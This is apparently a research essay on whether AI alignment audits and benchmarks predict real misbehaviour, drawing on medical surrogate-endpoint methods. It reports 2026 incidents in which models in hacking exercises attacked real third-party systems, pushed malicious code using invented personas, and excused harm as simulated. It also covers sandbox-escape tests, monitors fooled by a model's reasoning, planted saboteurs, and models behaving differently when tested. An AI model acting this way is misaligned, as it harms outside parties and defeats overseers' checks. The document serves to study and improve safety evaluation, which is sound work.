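### Agreement with ordinary conversations

One result seemed to support the audit scores. In June 2026, Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of old ChatGPT conversations, and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in Leike's chart of Petri scores. For those eleven, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

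This is surprising, because Petri tests for deception and resistance to oversight in invented crises, while most WildChat conversations are short and ordinary. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations, but don't know which is correct. Everyday behaviour may reflect a general tendency that also governs what a model does when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on everyday faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, and be a poor measure of the rare failures Petri was designed to find.

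The comparison is somewhat uncertain. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of the models in Leike's chart from their release dates, and the judge was an OpenAI model, which may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. Newer models also tended to do better on both measures, so any measure that improves over time would show some of the same agreement.

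The WildChat and Petri rankings also don't measure real outcomes. WildChat agreed much less closely with real misbehaviour than with Petri, and its forecasts were least accurate for agents. If Petri measures much the same thing, it probably has the same weakness, and the incidents of summer 2026 all involved agents.

### The incidents

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and found a fourth in August. In each, a model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, breaking into a simulated network to find secret data. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. Anthropic had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests.

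In the most serious case, Anthropic says Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside computers installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that were checking new packages. The model then entered a company's database using login details leaked by one of the 15. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and took and altered its user data. An unreleased research model and an early version of Opus 4.6 each broke into an unrelated party's system after losing access to its assigned target.

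On 4 August, AISI disclosed a separate case that occurred during its own hacking exercises, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

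Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 acted this way in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. If the runs were independent and the two models equally prone to such actions, there would be a less than 2% chance of Mythos 5 accounting for at least nine of the ten such runs. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. The difference between the models is therefore less certain than it looks.

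These cases count against the audits only if the models were misaligned rather than mistaken. In July, Anthropic said the models were mistaken and called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as part of the simulation in their reasoning. It withdrew this explanation in September after running several experiments. When it showed each result from the incident by itself to a separate copy of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions.

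Anthropic also replayed the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, adding evidence that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Telling it bluntly that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by that route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A mistaken belief therefore explains only part of what the model did. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and "biased reasoning", or interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on.

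Opus 4.7 had a different fault. Its reasoning identified the company as real but assumed that the exercise covered it. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model accessed the company's site from 69% to 23%, and in most of the remaining cases it only read data. An audit would need different scenarios to find each of these faults.

### What the tests before release had found

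In June, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5 about level with Opus 4.8 on broad measures of alignment, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of all its other models. On Petri, Mythos 5 tied with other recent Claude models for the best results on nearly every measure. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

Some narrower tests in the June system card did point in the right direction. Anthropic took real coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive, cut them off just before the destructive action, and let other models continue. Mythos 5 took destructive actions and bypassed safeguards more often than Opus 4.8, and the damage it did tended to spread further. AISI ran a similar test with sessions in which the model appeared to have already begun sabotaging safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage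 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

The test result that most closely matched the incidents came from Andon Labs, which has models run a simulated vending-machine business. Andon Labs reported that Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, justified its own misconduct more than any other model the company had tested. Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation" and then proposed it anyway to stabilise the market. At one point it reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because the customers weren't real. A month later, Mythos 5 gave similar reasons for attacking real systems.

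These warnings are much easier to pick out now than they were in June. The system card reports well over a hundred results, and many were reassuring. In AISI's main test, for example, Mythos 5 never sabotaged safety research unless it was continuing sabotage that had already begun. AISI also said it was unsure what the 14% meant for real use. In Anthropic's monitoring of its employees' use, the model got round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 replies. The system card contained useful evidence, but the overall score did not reflect it, and nobody had established which narrower tests deserved the most weight.

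### Two versions of Mythos 5

The audit may have come closer to giving a warning during training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained on tasks meant to teach it limits, such as an impossible task that earned a reward only if the model accepted failure. The second was trained without those tasks and was also penalised for needless clarifying questions. It did slightly worse in alignment evaluations, but the gap was within the run-to-run variation Anthropic had seen before, and the model was about level with Mythos Preview. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

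Anthropic is now reasonably confident that removing those tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training a version of the model from midway through training, using more such tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a test of biased reasoning scored from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The version that did better in the evaluations was therefore the better one, but the difference had been too small for Anthropic to act on.

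More testing might have helped, depending on where the variation came from. If scores vary because investigators try different things, four times as many sessions would halve the margin of error. If two training runs with the same recipe produce models that behave differently, more sessions can't help, and a developer would have to train several copies of a very expensive model. Anthropic doesn't say which kind of variation it meant. Its decision resembles OpenAI's over GPT-4o, when OpenAI gave more weight to clear signs that people liked the new version than to a faint sign of trouble.

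### Tests built after the incidents

Anthropic then used its auditing system to build new tests modelled on the incidents. One test gives the model a hacking exercise on a realistic simulated internet, which it can solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. Another test gives the model ordinary software tasks that it can't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it works in.

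| Model | Overall rating in June, compared with Mythos 5 | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Worse | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worse | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Worse | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About level | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Not yet rated | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not yet rated | 31% | 15% |
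| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not yet rated | 33% | 0% |

In June, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 above the three older models in the table. In the hacking exercise, both did worse than all three. With five models, the two rated highest would finish in the bottom two places by chance one time in ten, so the result is suggestive but far from conclusive. The sandbox results were closer to the June rating. Opus 4.8 did best of the five, but Mythos 5 did worse than every model except Sonnet 4.6.

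The two tests also show different trends. Attempts to leave the sandbox became much rarer in newer models, roughly as Leike's chart would suggest. In the hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 but somewhat worse than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A developer who compared the new models only with Mythos 5 would see a large improvement, even though the rate of severe harm was no lower than before Mythos 5.

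Anthropic advises caution about the exact order of the models and about the rates. The investigator tries to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear limits. Anthropic designed the exercise to reproduce things Mythos 5 had already done. The 82% therefore shows that a simulation can bring out the failure, but not that anyone would have thought to build this one in June.

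A third test imitated parts of an attack from an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its results were different again, with none of the eight models in the table, including Mythos 5, carrying out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat carried it out in 38% of runs, so the test can detect a badly behaved model.

Mythos 5 did not stand out on Anthropic's measure of biased reasoning either, although the company considered this fault especially concerning in the incident. It averaged about 4 over 60 runs, slightly better than Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at about 4.5 to 4.7. Older models averaged up to 5.9, while Mythos Preview averaged 2.4, Opus 5 about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. These figures support calling Mythos 5 an outlier only on recklessness, although Anthropic's introduction describes it as an apparent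 outlier on tests of both biased reasoning and recklessness. The introduction also states that Mythos 5 did worst in all the simulations, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often.

### How much the incidents count against audits

Anthropic argues that the incidents did not reveal a new kind of misalignment. Its earlier system cards had described milder forms of recklessness and biased reasoning. It also found no sign that the models coordinated, tried to evade oversight in these four incidents or had goals beyond their tasks. This is a fair defence of audits as a way to discover kinds of failure. But developers also use audits to decide whether a model is safe enough to release or to run without close supervision, which requires knowing how severe the failures can get.

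The models were also tested under unusual conditions, with permission to hack, no safeguards and, in several cases, a task they couldn't complete. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI points out that the public can't use the models in that configuration. The evidence suggests that conditions matter a great deal. Anthropic's July disclosure covered six runs from a search of about 141,000 transcripts, while about a fifth of AISI's runs with Mythos 5 went wrong. These rates aren't directly comparable because the models and exercises were different.

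This reply is weaker because Anthropic designed the audits to explore edge cases rather than to forecast ordinary use. It had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Impossible tasks aren't that unusual, either. Employees and customers set them by accident, and AISI (2026) notes that people increasingly use models for long tasks without human supervision.

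The small number of events is a better reason for caution. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, four of which targeted the same company. Mythos 5 was responsible for the most serious case in both Anthropic's exercises and AISI's, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation, but both sets were hacking exercises with open internet access. The incidents are strong evidence that a model with a good audit score can still misbehave severely. They are much weaker evidence that audits rank models wrongly, because only a few models had the opportunity to do something similar and the number of runs differed between them.

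### The October analyses and newer models

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created AISI's exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies had the same problems, though less prominently, which makes it harder to blame the failure on one unlucky training run.

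Anthropic published its own assessment of AISI's incident on the same day. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the behaviour severe and found both overreach and dishonesty. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training or from recognising the test. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, which favours training as the explanation. But the two newer models did severe harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Neither result shows what they would do on the real internet.

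Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful actions in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. A finding from Anthropic supports this advice. One of its monitors, a language model that reads transcripts after the fact, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, but about half when Mythos 5's reasoning was removed. The judge in an audit reads transcripts in much the same way, so a model that explains away the harm it does may also earn a better audit score.

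Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which trained the models, ran the audits and investigated their failure. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents independently, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period. AISI also plans a METR review of its own incident.

OpenAI rated a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But in September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (inserting malicious code into software that others install) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

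## How to check an indicator before relying on it

Anthropic and AISI did not learn how much an audit score could miss until models had attacked real systems. Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades, because testing a drug by waiting for deaths is slow. They have worked out when an indicator can stand in for an outcome, and they have examples of the damage done when it can't.

### The CAST trial

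After a heart attack, many people have extra, early heartbeats, and those with many of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, expecting this to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested that assumption. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, it enrolled people who had had a heart attack in the past two years and had at least six extra beats an hour. Doctors first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, and then the patient was randomly assigned to that drug or a placebo, so everyone assigned had already responded well by the indicator.

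NEJM Journal Watch gives the total deaths after an average of ten months for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. The table also breaks the deaths down by cause.

| Cause of death | On either drug (755 patients) | On placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate, causing about one additional death for every 21 people treated. Most of the additional deaths came from irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The researchers stopped using both drugs in 1989. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* describes a second trial, of a third drug, that also ended early because too many patients died.

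Other medical indicators have proved reliable. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* describes blood pressure as a well-established indicator for cardiovascular disease, and pressure inside the eye as one for glaucoma. It also cites a review of 626 trials, 17% of which used a surrogate indicator as their main outcome. Only a third of that 17% discussed whether the surrogate was valid.

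### What a surrogate has to do

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A surrogate should give a valid test of whether a treatment affects the true outcome at all. If *Z* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *T* the true outcome, this essentially requires

P(*T* | *S*) ≠ P(*T*) and P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

The first condition means that the surrogate carries some information about the outcome. The second, which is much harder to meet, means that once you know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment the patient had doesn't help you predict the outcome.

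For an AI benchmark, *Z* could be the training method, *S* the score and *T* misbehaviour in real use. Two models with the same score should then misbehave equally often, whichever training method was used. Model D in the invented example at the start failed this condition, because after retraining it scored close to model A but misbehaved 15 times as often.

Thomas Fleming and David DeMets explained in 1996 why surrogates often fail. An indicator may be a by-product of a disease that plays no part in killing the patient, so a drug can change it without helping. A disease may also do harm in several ways, while the drug affects only the one the indicator reflects. Or the drug may have effects that the indicator doesn't reflect, as in CAST. In *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*, DeMets therefore requires a surrogate to predict the outcome and to capture all of the treatment's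 effects on it.

The last two problems also occur in AI. Training a model to refuse harmful requests in chat may not change how it uses tools. Filtering toxic text out of training data lowered a model's toxicity score but also made the model worse at predicting text about minorities, which the score didn't measure.

### Patients and trials

Prentice's conditions are hard to verify in practice. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, write that the conditions remain important as concepts but have not led to convincing claims that a surrogate works. Cancer researchers now usually look at two correlations instead. The first, across patients, shows whether those who do better on the indicator live longer. The second, across randomised trials, shows whether treatments that improve the indicator more also improve the outcome more.

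An indicator can do very well on the comparison of patients and fail the comparison of trials. Some people with breast cancer take drugs before surgery, and the surgeon sometimes finds no cancer left. These patients relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. Across 12 trials, however, a treatment's effect on the share of patients with no cancer left barely predicted its effect on relapse and death. The table shows this result and three others from Buyse and colleagues. R² is the share of the variation in treatments' effects on the outcome that is explained by their effects on the indicator.

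| Cancer | Indicator | Outcome | Trials | R² across trials (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, drugs before surgery | No cancer left at surgery | Time without relapse or death | 12 | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) |
| HER2-positive breast, drugs after surgery | Time without disease | Survival | 8 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |
| Advanced bowel, earlier analysis | Time before the cancer grows | Survival | 10 | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
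| Advanced bowel, later analysis | Time before the cancer grows | Survival | 22 | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |

The breast cancer indicator in the second row could save a lot of time. It took about 13 years for 20% of the patients to die, but only about six for 20% to relapse or die. However, the figure of 0.85 leaves out one trial that didn't fit the pattern.

Buyse and colleagues give several reasons why the two comparisons can disagree. People with milder cancer tend to do better on both the indicator and the outcome, so the indicator and outcome correlate across patients even if changing the indicator does nothing. A treatment may also affect survival directly, for example by being toxic. Doctors also respond to the indicator. If they treat patients with remaining cancer more aggressively and this works, those patients catch up, and the indicator seems to have predicted nothing. Better treatments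 for bowel cancer that has started growing again may likewise explain the fall from 0.98 to 0.46.

Like the comparison of patients, most comparisons of AI indicators with outcomes ask whether finished models with better scores behave better. General capability or a generally careful developer can improve both scores and behavior, just as mild cancer can improve both measures in patients. Developers also respond to bad scores. Hidden instructions in web pages often hijacked Mythos 5 in Anthropic's tests, but almost never did after Anthropic added its newer browser safeguards. A researcher who compared customer incidents with scores from the tests without safeguards might conclude that the scores were worthless, even though the developer had fixed the problem because of them.

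### Five checks for an AI indicator

*Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* cites an international guideline on the evidence for a surrogate. The evidence is stronger if there is a plausible biological link, if the surrogate predicts the outcome among patients, and if treatments' effects on the surrogate match their effects on the outcome. AI researchers usually have a plausible link and sometimes a correlation across models. The checks below would supply more of the missing evidence. Testers should set the thresholds for failure before they start.

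| Check | Procedure | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the forecast first | Before anyone knows the outcome, publish a predicted range for it and the rule for scoring the prediction | Outcomes fall outside the ranges more often than the forecaster allowed for |
| Beat a cheap baseline | Predict the same outcomes with the indicator and with something simpler, and score both by the same rule | The indicator's errors are not clearly smaller |
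| Change the indicator by several methods | Improve one model's score in unrelated ways and measure the outcome after each | The outcome doesn't improve, or improves with only some of the methods |
| Plant faults | Give testers a mix of faulty and sound models without telling them which is which | They miss many of the faults or flag many of the sound models |
| Re-test after optimisation | Train or select models hard on the indicator, then measure the outcome again | The score keeps improving while the outcome stalls or gets worse |

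A published forecast, such as OpenAI's registered forecasts of misbehaviour, stops researchers from deciding afterwards which comparison mattered. It also defines failure precisely. If a developer publishes 95% ranges for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, about one should miss by chance. If the ranges are right and the misses are independent, the chance of four or more misses is less than 2%, so four misses would be good evidence that the method is overconfident.

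The baseline should be whatever the developer could use with almost no effort, such as last year's rate, a capability score or a plain prompt. It should be set up as carefully as the indicator. For example, sparse autoencoders seemed to beat simpler methods on many more tasks when only the autoencoders used the whole text than when both did.

Changing the indicator by several methods is the closest equivalent to comparing trials. Suppose a developer halves benchmark failures in one copy of a model by adding examples of refusals, and in another by filtering the training text. If real misbehaviour halves only in the filtered copy, the score is a reasonable guide to the effect of filtering but a poor guide to the effect of refusal training, and pooling the two results would hide this difference. The two ways of changing WEAT scores likewise gave opposite results for one measure of bias in hate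 speech detection. Buyse and colleagues warn that a surrogate validated on older drugs may fail for a drug that works in a new way, and the same caution applies to new training methods.

Indicators need re-testing because they can lose their validity, as translation metrics did between yearly contests. A developer can find out how this happens without waiting years by deliberately over-optimising a small model against the indicator and recording where the outcome it should predict stops improving. The developer can also reserve a second version of the test that nobody uses for training or for choosing between models. If scores rise only on the working version, the developer has probably been fitting the test. A rise on both versions suggests real improvement, but less conclusively, because the two may share a flaw.

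### Planted faults

Serious misalignment is rare, so researchers usually have to create it to test whether an audit would find it. They train models to have a known fault, then ask auditors to look for it without telling them what it is. In a 2025 exercise led by Samuel Marks at Anthropic, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, used this approach on the kind of audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who normally does these audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

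He identified all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the others. Someone guessing would get all five right one time in 32, or one time in ten if they knew there were three saboteurs.

The automated scores and reports alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but the evidence disappeared when it averaged over thousands of them, many of which contained other odd behaviour. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. The sabotage was hard to detect partly because the harmless versions used for comparison behaved worse than the Claude Sonnet 4.5 that customers used. Treutlein and colleagues say the averages would have exposed all three saboteurs if they had been compared with the customer version.

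This test was easy in one respect, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. Passing a planted-fault test is also evidence about faults like the planted ones, and this test covered only one kind. The audit could catch a model with the goal of harming Anthropic, but six months later Mythos 5 attacked real systems out of what Anthropic calls recklessness, with no sign of such a goal.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of hidden behaviours. They planted 14, such as flattery, a hidden preference for Russian interests and inventing citations, across 56 models, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table shows how often the investigator succeeded when it could only chat with the model (the baseline)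 and when it had some additional tools.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus letting the investigator write such openings itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

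Some tools made the investigator worse. Petri's summaries led the investigator to focus on dramatic scenarios such as self-preservation and to ask far fewer questions of its own. Steering towards honesty made models report faults they didn't have. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could reveal useful evidence in separate tests without helping the investigator reach the right answer. Comparing the tools with the chat-only baseline showed that a tool's score in a separate test is a weak indicator of its value in an audit.

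An audit's success depends as much on how researchers planted the fault as on which tool the investigator uses. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which Sheshadri and colleagues had trained on documents describing the behaviour, with a simpler method to stop them confessing. The rate was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On that group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that, across 163 models with planted biases, the auditor found a bias more often when the model put it into words more often (rank correlation 0.79). Tests on models that readily describe their faults will therefore overstate how well an audit works.

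A planted-fault test gives a detection rate *d*, the share of faulty models that the audit catches, and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of sound models that it flags. These determine how much a clean result is worth. If the chance of a fault was *q* before the audit, then after a clean result it is

*q*(1 − *d*) / (*q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)).

*CleanScore* (2026) proposes a strict rule for detecting models that do unfairly well on the published form of a benchmark's questions. Its designers tested the rule by planting an advantage of ten percentage points in simulated audits of 200 questions. The rule detected the advantage in 5% of audits of one benchmark and 11% of another, and raised a false alarm in at most 0.4% of audits with no advantage. If the chance of such an advantage on the first benchmark was 50% beforehand, a clean result would lower it only to about 49%. A clean result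 from an audit that detected the advantage 96% of the time, with equally few false alarms, would lower it to 4%. Without the planted advantage, a long series of clean results might have looked reassuring. The designers registered a larger audit in response to these figures.

### How much data a check needs

Few studies of AI indicators compare more than a couple of dozen models, which leaves their correlations very uncertain. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation *r* between *n* independent models comes from converting it to

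*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)),

adding and subtracting 1.96/√(*n* − 3), and converting the results back. With *r* = 0.7 and eight models, *z* is 0.867 and the margin is 0.877. The ends are −0.009 and 1.744, which correspond to correlations of −0.01 and 0.94.

| Models compared | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.01 to 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.37 to 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
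| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 |

With eight models, a correlation of 0.7 is compatible with both a nearly perfect indicator and a useless one. The real uncertainty is often larger because models from one company share training data and methods. Eight of them may provide little more information than three or four unrelated models. Trying many indicators and reporting only the best also overstates that indicator's correlation.

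For rare failures, the number of trials matters more than the number of models. If a model fails with probability *p* in each of *N* independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/*N*, with 95% confidence. If 100,000 trials produce no failures, the bound is about 0.003%, so a service with a billion requests could still produce 30,000 failures. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

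This calculation assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only a share *d*, the limit becomes 3/(*dN*). A grader that catches one failure in five raises the limit for 100,000 trials from 0.003% to 0.015%. Researchers can estimate *d* by planting failures among the transcripts. The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test, however many trials researchers run.

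Detecting an improvement takes even more data. Suppose retraining halves a failure rate from 10 to 5 per 100,000 replies. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, a developer would need to grade about 470,000 replies from each version. A check on a few thousand replies would usually find no failures in either version, so it wouldn't show whether the retraining had worked.

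### A laboratory trial of AI help

Researchers have run a medical-style trial to check biology benchmarks, which developers use as an indicator of whether AI could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Early in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. To find out what such scores meant in a laboratory, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience for their study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

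The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants used harmless materials to work on tasks that imitate steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

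Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks. In a companion study, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI (about 21 of the 77 people) and 12% without. Because the researchers had collected these predictions beforehand, nobody could claim afterwards that everyone had expected the result.

The trial doesn't rule out that AI helped. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, though chance could explain the difference. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks combined, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. Its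 clearest result is that the experts' forecast for people with AI was far too high.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices answered questions and solved biology problems on a computer, and those using AI models from the same period were 4.16 times as accurate as those without AI. The study measured what people achieved with AI, which should make it a better indicator than a model's own score, but it too suggested much more help than people got in the laboratory. The tasks differed in many ways besides the setting, so the two figures don't measure how much the laboratory alone reduced the benefit.

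Hong and colleagues suggest that novices couldn't recognise bad advice or didn't know how to get good advice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. The 2025 result is therefore not a safe estimate for current models, and a new trial might find a larger benefit.

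The trial also tested access to AI in general, since everyone in the AI group could use any of the models. It did not test whether models with higher benchmark scores help more. Validating a benchmark would require separate groups using models with different scores, and each group would have to be large because completion rates were so low.

Trials like this are too slow to run for every release. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers writes that four new frontier models came out during the trial. A team of four spent more than a year setting it up, although it cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of a major biology benchmark. The organiser proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to validate the quicker tests that developers run in between, much as cancer researchers use completed trials to validate a surrogate. The organiser adds that this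 works only if the developer can tighten the safeguards after release, so it wouldn't suit a model that anyone can download.

### What nobody can check in advance

All of these checks need an outcome, or a planted substitute for one. Some outcomes that alignment researchers worry about most, such as AI systems permanently escaping human control, have never occurred. Because these outcomes are the same for every model, nobody can calculate how well an indicator correlates with them. Their absence is also only weak evidence that they are unlikely. If they happened at random at a steady rate, three years without one would rule out only rates above about one a year at the 95% confidence level, and a steady rate is doubtful because the models keep changing. Researchers can study milder failures instead, but they can't yet test whether these rise and fall with the catastrophic ones.

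An audit can also miss a model that behaves differently when tested. Treutlein and colleagues point out that a model intent on sabotage might act only when certain that it was in real use. Such a model would score well on the audit and on every other test it recognised. Researchers can train a model to do this and see whether an audit catches it, but they choose the clues that the model responds to, and another model may respond to different ones. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of the kind they used changes a small, readable part of a model, while a fault that arose during ordinary training might be spread more widely.

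Even a well-measured detection rate may not hold for later models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show that audited alignment can stay flat while true alignment collapses, if audits become worse at finding failures as models grow. Suppose a model fails in 20 of every 1,000 tasks and an audit catches half of those failures, so it finds ten. If a later model fails in 200 of every 1,000 tasks but conceals its failures well enough that the audit catches only 5% of them, the audit again finds ten. The developer could discover the difference only by measuring the detection rate again on models that conceal their failures as well as the later model does.
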